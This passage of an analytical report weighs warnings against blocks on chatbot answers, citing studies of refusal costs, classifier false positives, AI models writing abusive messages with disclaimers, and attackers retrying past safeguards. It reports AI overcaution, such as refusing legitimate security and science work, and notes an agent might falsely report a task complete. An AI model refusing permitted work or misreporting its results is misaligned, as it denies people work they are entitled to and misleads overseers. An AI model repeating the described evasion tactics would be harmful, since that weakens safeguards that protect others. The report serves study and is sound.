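| Blur filter on a false post | Interactions per person | 0.90 | 0.60 | 33% |

An average of these reductions would be a poor estimate of e for a chatbot. The largest reduction comes from an experiment in which people could get what they wanted from the next search result. The smaller ones come from posts and videos that people hadn't asked for, so they lost almost nothing by moving on. A chatbot user has asked for the answer, and if a notice covers it, the obvious way to get it is to click. This suggests that a chatbot's interstitials would turn back fewer people than the search experiment did.

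In the browser data, by contrast, most users turned back from malware when warned, even though they too had chosen the page they were trying to open. But they believed that the page could damage their own computers, and the warnings were nearly always right. A notice on a chatbot's answer might work equally well if it named a specific danger to the reader, such as a mistake in a dose they were about to take, and if it rarely appeared without good reason.

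Chatbot users also read alone and may never share the answer. The main risk is that they believe it or act on it, and the experiments on sharing and commenting provide little evidence about that. In Horne's data, trust in a post and willingness to share it were only weakly correlated (0.3), so a fall in one does not reliably predict a fall in the other. His results on trust are more useful here, because a reader who trusts bad medical advice less is presumably less likely to follow it.

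How soon a user starts ignoring the notices depends on how often the classifier wrongly flags the answers that person gets. Someone who gets 20 harmless answers a day would see a mistaken notice about once in 100 days if the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of them. At the 15% rate that the best classifier in *TRACE* had on its test answers, the same person would see three a day. If people start ignoring notices as quickly as Facebook's users did, most of the drop in attention would come within two days. Clinicians and others whose work often triggers the classifier would see the most notices, so they would be the least likely to read an important one.

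None of these experiments shows what a notice does for someone thinking about suicide. The participants were students, survey panel members and ordinary internet users, and the researchers measured whether they clicked, watched, trusted or shared. When the paracetamol answer reaches a person in crisis, the most important purpose of the notice is to get them to seek help. The share of people who skip the answer doesn't measure that, since someone could read all of it and still call the helpline because of the notice.

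### An experiment on chatbot answers

A chatbot company could find out much more by randomly assigning volunteers to one of five groups for several weeks.

| Group | What happens to a flagged answer |
|---|---|
| Show | The answer appears with no notice. |
| Contextual | A notice under the answer names the risk. |
| Bare click | The user has to click to open the answer, with no reason given. |
| Interstitial | The user has to click, and the notice names the risk. |
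| Block | The service withholds the answer and says so. |

Comparing the bare click with the interstitial would show how much effect the information has beyond the friction. If the two had the same effect, supporters of warnings could no longer claim that the notice helps people make an informed choice. Comparing the contextual notice with the interstitial would show whether the service needs to cover the answer.

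Researchers can't ethically hand out dangerous instructions, but they could use tasks in which a bad answer costs money. Volunteers might plan a budget with a chatbot's help and earn a bonus for getting it right. Some answers would contain a serious mistake, and the classifier would flag most of these along with some correct answers. Following a mistaken answer would reduce the bonus, and so would ignoring a correct one. Researchers could then measure, in money, both the harm that warnings prevent and the value they destroy.

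Researchers should also vary the share of flags that are correct, perhaps from 10% to 90%, to test whether people treat unreliable notices as they treat SSL warnings. If people who saw notices on other answers believed the mistakes the classifier missed more often than people who saw no notices, that would show an implied truth effect. Volunteers should be free to use a search engine or another chatbot, and researchers should record this, with their consent, to see where they go after an answer is blocked.

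The experiment would need a manageable number of volunteers. If half of them follow a particular bad answer when it has no notice, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%. That is 8,000 in total for each level of accuracy.

Losing a bonus is a poor substitute for a threat to someone's life, so the results wouldn't be enough to decide how to handle the paracetamol answer when the reader may be in crisis. To study that case, a company could work with clinicians to write two notices they consider equally safe, show each to a random half of the users whose answers trigger the self-harm classifier, and compare how many in each group open the helpline link.

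## What it costs to withhold harmless answers

The cost of blocking a harmless answer, B in the cost rule, combines several losses, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

| Cost | Example | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Lost answer | The nursing student never learns the lethal dose | Test scores with and without the blocked answers |
| Lost time | A researcher rewords a request five times | Companies' targets for reviewing applications, which leave out time spent rewording |
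| Lost trust | A subscriber concludes that the model has got worse | Ratings of refusals, and votes on them |
| Departure | A security analyst moves to a model with fewer safeguards | Whether users continue the same conversation |
| Broken automated work | An agent stops halfway through an overnight task | Pass rates on tests of agents |

### How people rate a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to make requests to chatbots while playing someone with a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a humour book or looking for jokes to use against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, in five styles. Each participant rated eight answers, giving 3,840 ratings.

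| Style | What the nursing student might read |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Explained refusal | The chatbot declines and says that the dose could help someone harm themselves. |
| Redirection | The chatbot declines, then offers general advice on using painkillers safely. |
| Partial compliance | The chatbot says that the danger depends on weight and liver health, gives no figure and doesn't mention leaving one out. |
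| Full compliance | The chatbot gives the dose and explains the timing. |

Participants liked every kind of refusal less than a full answer. Direct refusals scored lowest on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much, and the other two styles fell in between. A service could apparently make a block much less annoying by changing what it shows in place of the flagged answer.

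Part of that advantage may come from hiding the refusal, though. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative and contains no statement of refusal. Participants liked it more than redirection, which also offers related information but includes an open refusal.

Satisfaction ratings also don't distinguish mistaken refusals from justified ones. Participants preferred full answers even when playing someone with a malicious motive. In that role, they reacted more negatively to justified refusals than participants with harmless motives did to mistaken ones. A company that tried only to minimise dissatisfaction would therefore help attackers too. The researchers couldn't check how well participants kept to their roles, so this is weak evidence about real attackers, but it does show that a refusal can be right even when users rate it poorly.

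Votes on chatbot answers show a similar dislike of refusals. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarises a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 of these votes, in which a model's win rate fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. The drop probably overstates the loss for an ordinary user, because Arena visitors usually saw the refusal beside another model's answer. Pasch also didn't adjust for differences between the requests that models refuse and the ones they answer.

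People may prefer a wrong answer to none. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 exchanges each in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. The exchanges included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The reason given for these refusals was a lack of reliable information, not safety. If people react to safety blocks in the same way, explanations will raise satisfaction least among those a classifier blocks most often.

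### Whether people carry on

Kireyev studied what users do after a refusal, using two large public collections of chatbot conversations. The same model sometimes refuses one request and answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after each outcome, adjusting for the prompt's content and moderation score. The analysis covered only prompts with at least a slight sign of risk.

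The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The reduction for GPT-4 fell from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 9.8 in the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

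Accounting for the prompts made a large difference for some models. Users of the open model Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. Once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts, the gap fell to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so a company that compared refused users with everyone else could badly overestimate how many users its refusals drive away.

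Continuing the conversation isn't always a good sign either. In the risky sample for GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. If the nursing student rewords her question four times, she counts as engaged, even though checking her textbook would have been faster.

Kireyev's figures also don't give B directly, because they mix justified refusals with mistaken ones and don't cover what users do after the conversation ends. Kireyev does cite a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. People seem to give up on a chatbot quickly, although the failures may not be why they left.

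### People whose work looks like misuse

People whose ordinary work resembles an attack lose more than averages show. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose. They tested three models from 2024 and counted vague, unusable advice as a refusal.

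The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. They refused some of the most urgent work most often, including 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against intruders and 34.3% of those for analysing malware. They refused no requests for help with reading logs.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to backfire: those requests were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for requests that didn't mention it. Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they wanted something risky, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded refused requests to remove the claim, and the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try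 what it refused on the first. Requests with both a security term and a claim of authorisation were refused 50% of the time, but the other percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

These models refused by themselves, but classifiers can also block harmless requests. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a request for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain how a worm stole login tokens. The request returned a policy block and a link to an application form, even though the worm targeted Claude Code itself.

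Llama Guard flagged 7.4% of harmless clinical questions. At that rate, a doctor who asked 20 such questions a day would have one or two answers withheld. People who write about being gay or Muslim also risk losing harmless answers because of patterns in classifiers' training data.

A person can reword a refused request, but an agent working unattended may not be able to. If an agent's task takes 200 steps and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked by mistake, nearly 10% of such tasks would be blocked at least once. Campbell and colleagues warn that a mistaken block could cause a defensive agent to fail silently, reporting the job complete while the system remained exposed.

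### Fable 5 in use

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that it described as "stricter than would be ideal". In an extreme case described in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and no code or files were involved. The checks also read a user's stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A disease researcher's memory might mention pathogens, which could explain the switches, but this is only a guess.

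Independent testers ran into the same safeguards. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts, several couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It published scores both with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and with every refusal counted as a failure:

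| Vals AI test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |

A buyer who looked only at the overall index would have missed almost all of the loss in science. On GPQA, Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5 refused them. These are exam questions with known answers, so few if any of the refusals can have prevented harm. The scores also show how much B depends on what the service does when an answer is flagged. Fable 5 still ranked second with the fallback, but blocking would have denied users correct answers to more than a third of the exam.

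Fallback may be less effective for long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with software, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may have been harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required everything sent to the model to be kept for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its secret questions.

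In July 2026, Fable 5 returned from its export-control suspension with a stricter classifier. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and the new classifier blocked their method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The company's tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the stricter classifier added little direct protection. The extra false positives may still have been worthwhile for users if the change helped to end the suspension.

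The stricter classifier also affected trust. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), users insisted that the model was dumber after its return, until an outside tester found that its weights were unchanged and that a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. Its August update to the biology classifier was meant to let through everyday questions, such as what a lab result means or what might explain a symptom. The launch version had therefore affected patients as well as biologists. But Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

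Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of that reduction comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and its predecessor mostly wasn't, so the figure doesn't mean that the classifier makes 60% fewer mistakes on the same requests.

The announcement also gives an unusually direct measure of the remaining performance loss, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test for agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 completed about 8% fewer tasks, even with Opus 4.8 taking over when the cybersecurity classifier intervened. Paddo attributes the gap to safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic says only that its safeguards probably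 lowered the score, and some of the difference could be chance.

Anthropic also charges users for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, including harmless requests blocked by mistake. This applies to requests flagged for biology, distillation, or the AI-development work that a hidden safeguard once covered. Anthropic says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories.

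### Why a company might accept these costs

Fewer than one in 20 Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback at launch, so defenders of wide blocks can argue that most users lose very little. The losses fall mainly on people in fields such as biology and security, some of whom can't use the model for their jobs.

The main remedy for such concentrated losses is trusted access, in which a company checks who someone is and what they do, then relaxes the safeguards on their account. This avoids the difficulty Campbell and colleagues' students had, because an identity check is harder for an attacker to fake than a typed claim of authorisation. The security blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the approach to the checks banks make before opening an account.

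Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers of access since October 2026, and the company aims to respond to applications within seven business days. Independent researchers can get only the tier for defensive work. Anthropic may turn down organisations that it can't verify, whose main business isn't defence, or whose legal environment might force them to share their access. It is also more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data, so some of them give up privacy to get answers that would otherwise be withheld.

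Biologists have waited longer. In June, Anthropic expected some of them to have access within weeks. By September, it had enrolled its first participants and was still preparing to admit more biologists. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some life scientists, and it offers a less restricted service to selected institutions under contract. A scientist at a small laboratory without a contract would still face the standard safeguards.

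Trusted access does not help a nursing student who has one question and an exam that afternoon. An appeal helps only if somebody answers it within hours. Anthropic says that reports of mistaken blocks help it improve its safeguards, but those improvements mostly benefit later users.

Even a large total cost can be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. Suppose a service wrongly blocks 100,000 answers a day and each block costs its user $2 in lost time, for a total of $73 million a year. If the blocks guard against an attack that would do $100 billion of damage, they are worth that cost as long as they reduce the yearly chance of the attack by at least 0.073 percentage points, or about one in 1,400.

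These numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides need to argue about. A critic who thinks attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere will put the reduction close to zero. A critic can also object to the $2, because some withheld answers protect people. If a hospital's security team can't get help with malware during an attack, patients may suffer, and a delay to a new drug can lead to deaths. Counting grave harms only when they come from misuse would bias the comparison towards blocking.

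### What happens after a wrongful block

None of these studies follows people after a mistaken block. A company could do this for low-stakes flags, such as those for mild insults or general financial advice. It would show a random sample of the flagged answers and block the rest, then have reviewers judge all of them without knowing which ones users had seen. Among the answers reviewers found harmless, any difference between what users did after seeing an answer and what they did after a block would be an effect of wrongful blocking.

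The company could record whether users reworded the request, gave up or came back the following month. It would also have to ask volunteers where else they looked, since its logs don't record that. B would be small if most people found a correct answer within two minutes. If many settled for a wrong answer from a worse source, B would be larger than their satisfaction suggested, because Nahar and colleagues' participants were happier with false answers than with refusals.

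Kireyev points out that such trials mean deliberately answering risky requests, so a company couldn't run one on answers about pathogens. It could learn something from trusted access instead. When more qualified biologists apply than the company can admit at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and compare how much research they finish with how much the biologists still waiting finish over the same period.

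## What warnings and blocks achieve against people who mean harm

Wrongful blocks deny biologists, doctors and security analysts answers they need, and a service accepts this partly to stop the few users who mean harm. A warning hinders honest users much less, but it works only if the reader chooses to heed it. Someone who means harm has no reason to turn back, and may even take the warning as a sign that the answer is the right one. So e, the share of harm that a warning prevents, is close to zero for that reader, however well the company words the warning.

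### Harmful text with a disclaimer

AI systems sometimes write harmful text and warn about it in the same answer. To count how often this happens, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, sent 1,600 prompts to each of six systems in December 2025 and coded the 9,600 outputs. Each prompt asked for a short message justifying digital abuse, such as tracking or threatening someone. The recipients ranged from a spouse to a stranger.

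| System | Refused | Complied with a warning | Complied without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 43 | 11 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 13 | 1,573 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 5 | 1,589 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 3 | 1,594 |
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

Lyu and colleagues call the middle outcome "warning plus compliance" and count it as a failure to refuse, because the user can still use the text. Counting it this way affects the stricter systems most. Claude attached a warning to 80% of the abusive messages it wrote, and ChatGPT to 48%. If answers with warnings counted as safe, Claude's failure rate would fall from 3.4% to 0.7%.

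The stricter count is the right one for this kind of request, because the user sees the disclaimer but can delete it before sending the message to the victim. In the samples that Lyu and colleagues describe, Claude typically began by calling the behaviour wrong or possibly illegal, then presented it as care or openness between partners, and ended with the message.

The generators wrote these warnings themselves, so the study doesn't test notices from a classifier. It also didn't record what people did with the answers. Some users might drop the idea after reading that tracking a partner could be illegal.

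A warning worked much better in the prompt than in the answer. When the researchers began each request with a note that an EU directive applied and that such content would count as harmful, all six systems refused nearly everything. A service could add such a note automatically, without relying on the abuser's goodwill.

### How a warning gets separated from its answer

Even people who would heed a warning may never see it. An app often receives the classifier's verdict as data separate from the answer, so users see no warning if the developer ignores the verdict. Someone who means harm can also build their own app and leave the warning out.

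In a finished chatbot, the notice is usually part of the page, so a user who copies the answer doesn't copy the notice. The answer can then reach people who never used the chatbot. If the nursing student pasted the paracetamol answer into her study group's chat, a classmate in crisis would read the lethal dose without the helpline number that appeared beside it, even though nobody in the group meant any harm.

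Anyone can remove a warning from an answer by deleting a sentence. Watermarks, hidden signals that software can detect, are harder to remove, and Anthropic embeds them in text that Claude writes. But Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermark may be undetectable if someone rewrites the text heavily, mixes it with other writing or uses only a short piece. The watermark also doesn't work as a warning, because it shows only that Claude processed the text, and it may appear on a person's own writing that Claude only proofread.

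### What happens to labels on AI images and videos

The best measurements of how long labels stay with AI content come from images and videos. Many AI tools attach Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA. A credential is a signed record of details such as what made a file and whether anyone edited it. The signature lets software detect changes to the record but doesn't prevent anyone from removing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials, so a missing credential proves nothing.

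In October 2025, reporters uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight stripped the video's credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

Larger tests followed. The news outlet Indicator posted AI images and videos on five platforms in 2025 and repeated the test in 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, though not every platform accepted every file.

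| Test | Uploads | Share that the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 33% |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | 61% |

Labelling has probably improved. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second test, but 14 of 17 files in the latest one. However, the tests used different files and platforms, so the trend can't be measured as precisely as the table implies.

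When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the credentials were gone, but the invisible watermarks that OpenAI's and Google's tools can detect had generally survived. This supports OpenAI's decision to use both methods. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that credentials contain more information, while watermarks can better survive changes such as screenshots.

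Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts, most of them from searches on subjects such as war and floods. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified, which had a median of 160,000 views. Labels also went missing in the upload tests, where nobody was trying to hide anything, so someone who wants to remove a label should succeed more often.

A label of origin also differs from a warning because it describes how someone made the content, not the harm the content could do. On the paracetamol answer, it would show the classmate that AI wrote the answer, but not that the dose could kill her. "Made with AI" can be true of both a cartoon cat and a faked speech by a president. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the C2PA standard wasn't designed to determine whether content is authentic. So these tests are good evidence about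 how easily labels get lost, but they don't show whether a safety warning would work if it stayed attached.

### China's ban on removing labels

A government can also make it illegal to remove a label. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on some AI content and hidden ones in the files' metadata. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or to offer tools for doing so. A user may ask for content without the visible label, but a service that agrees has to keep logs for at least six months, so the user loses some anonymity.

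In February 2026, TechNode (2026) reported that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called it the first major enforcement action disclosed since China's labelling rules began. In April, Chinese regulators punished three platforms for breaking the rules, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

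Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the largest figures, with 5.61 million items removed and action taken against more than 49,000 accounts by September. But the campaign also covered impersonation, false information and violent content. None of these totals shows how many people regulators punished for removing a label rather than for failing to add one.

Labels on AI-generated content remain easy to remove. Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, found that regulators had acted against label-removal services, but removal tools were still available on the code-sharing site GitHub and the shopping site Taobao. In early June she still found many unlabelled videos that were clearly AI-generated. Platforms had wrongly flagged human work as AI, and she argues that this increases demand for ways to evade detection.

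The amount of content makes enforcement harder. Xinhua says people in China produced more than 2 billion AI audio and video clips in 2025. Even if every item removed in the February campaign had been one of these clips, that would be less than 0.03% of them. The ban may still deter businesses that sell removal tools openly, but it is less likely to deter someone already planning a more serious crime.

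### Blocks and repeated attempts

Users can ignore a warning and use the answer it accompanies, but they can't use an answer that the service blocks before displaying it. However, classifiers miss some harmful answers, and expert red-teamers have found ways past strong classifiers. Attackers can also try again and, if the service tells them about each block, use that information to improve their next attempt.

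Suppose a classifier catches 99% of an attacker's attempts and its misses are independent. One attempt has a 1% chance of success, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The company can reduce this by closing the account after a set number of flags, k. The attacker then fails only if the classifier catches the first k attempts in a row, so the chance of getting at least one answer is:

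1 − 0.99^k

| Flags before the account closes | Chance of success with one account | With 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 18% | 98% |

Closing accounts makes a good classifier much more effective, but only if attackers can't easily open new ones. Attackers would do better than the table shows if they are skilled and learn from each failure, and worse if the classifier always recognises their subject.

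The same rule could shut out honest users. The doctor who loses one or two answers a day to Llama Guard's mistakes would reach five flags in about three and a half days. So a company needs people to review cases before it closes accounts. OpenAI says its staff may review flagged content, and that it considers severity and past or repeat violations when deciding what to do. But an attacker can keep trying during the review.

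A service that shows flagged answers with a warning can still record the flags and close the account later. This could limit the damage from an abuser who asks for a new threatening message every day, but it is too late if the first answer explains how to make a weapon. Monitoring also helps a warning deter people who don't care about the harm but don't want to lose their account. This may partly explain why people broke fewer rules after Facebook deleted one of their comments and warned them.

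A company can find patterns across conversations only if it keeps them, as Anthropic did for 30 days with Fable 5. Investigators can then connect requests that look harmless separately, but every user loses some privacy.

Anthropic bills some blocked requests at the model's normal rate, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. If such a request then goes to a fallback model, the user pays for both. An example in Anthropic's documentation has 412 input tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 blocked attempts of that length would cost about $41, which wouldn't deter a determined person. At 50,000 tokens each, they would cost $5,000.

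The charge is therefore a better deterrent to automated attacks with long prompts. It doesn't deter attackers who use stolen accounts. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output aren't charged, which spares honest security analysts but also attackers probing the same safeguard. These blocked requests still count towards Anthropic's limits on how many requests a customer can send.

Attackers can also trigger false positives to deny other people the service. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with classifiers that check images.

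### Where blocked users can go

A block on one service doesn't stop a user from trying another. Four of the six systems that Lyu and colleagues tested refused fewer than 1% of the abusive requests. A user whom Claude or ChatGPT refused could have got a similar message from any of those four, so Lyu and colleagues argue that the level of protection depends on the most permissive widely available system.

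Open-weight models make this problem harder because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. No company can then monitor the conversation, charge for failed attempts or close the account. Users can also remove a model's refusal training, as developers had done with two of the models in *TRACE*.

How much a block achieves depends on how good the alternatives are. A permissive chatbot can write an abusive message as well as a strict one can, so a block may only send the abuser elsewhere. But when Fable 5's biology block sends an attacker to a weaker model, the attacker loses any help that only Fable 5 could give, at least until other models catch up. Even a delay has some value, because governments and laboratories can use the time to prepare.

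Switching also takes effort. The experiments on friction suggest that small obstacles stop many people who don't care much about what they are doing, but they provide little evidence about people determined to cause harm.

### Harm without an adversary

Defenders of warnings can reply that most of the harm from chatbots may involve no attacker. The reader may be in distress, or may trust a wrong answer about medicine or money. Such readers may heed a warning, so warnings shouldn't be rejected just because attackers ignore them.

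The strength of this reply depends on how much of the harm is deliberate. Suppose a warning prevents 30% of accidental harm and none of the deliberate harm, while a block prevents 60% of accidental harm and 20% of deliberate harm, because most attackers get past it or go elsewhere.

| Share of harm that is deliberate | Prevented by a warning | Prevented by a block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 56% |
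| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 90% | 3% | 24% |

The block prevents more harm in every row. But when 10% of the harm is deliberate, the warning prevents about half as much as the block and still lets honest users read the answer. When 90% is deliberate, the warning prevents an eighth as much as the block. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a company could reasonably warn about doubtful financial advice and block instructions for weapons.

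The first column gives a share of harm, not of incidents, so one attack with a pathogen could outweigh thousands of mistakes about medicine. The true share is unknown. The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern harm to the chatbot's own users, which seems to support the defenders of warnings, but court cases probably undercount deliberate harm. Those users' families could find the conversations, while someone who receives an abusive message may never learn that a chatbot wrote it.

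### How to measure displacement

A company's count of blocked requests doesn't show how much misuse the blocks prevented, because it leaves out what the users did next. Researchers could find out more by paying people to obtain harmless but obscure information that a test classifier treats as forbidden. One group would use a chatbot with the classifier, another would use the same chatbot without it, and a third wouldn't have that chatbot. Everyone could also use any other source, and the researchers would record which ones they used.

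Suppose 60 of 100 people succeed with a chatbot that has no classifier, 45 succeed when the classifier is added, and 44 succeed without the chatbot. The classifier has prevented 15 successes, a quarter of the 60. Even a perfect classifier could have prevented only about 16, because 44 people could succeed without the chatbot. Improving the classifier would achieve almost nothing, and the company would do better to work with other providers on common standards. If instead only 10 people succeeded without the chatbot, most of the 45 would probably have succeeded by getting past the classifier, and a better one could prevent many more successes.

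The other sources would have to treat the stand-in information as they treat real dangerous material, which is hard to arrange. Volunteers working for a bonus may also give up sooner than a real attacker would.

Companies could check the results against real traffic. When one company starts blocking a type of request, such as messages justifying tracking a partner, the others could look for a rise in similar requests over the following weeks. They would compare this with changes in types of request for which no company had changed its rules. A rise about as large as the number of newly blocked requests would suggest that most users had moved to other companies.

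If requests elsewhere didn't rise, the blocked users might have given up or switched to open-weight models on their own computers. Company records can't show which they did. Police who examine a suspect's devices after a crime could sometimes find out, if they recorded which services had refused to help and where the suspect finally got the answer. But these cases leave out everyone who gave up after a block, so researchers would need the experiment as well.
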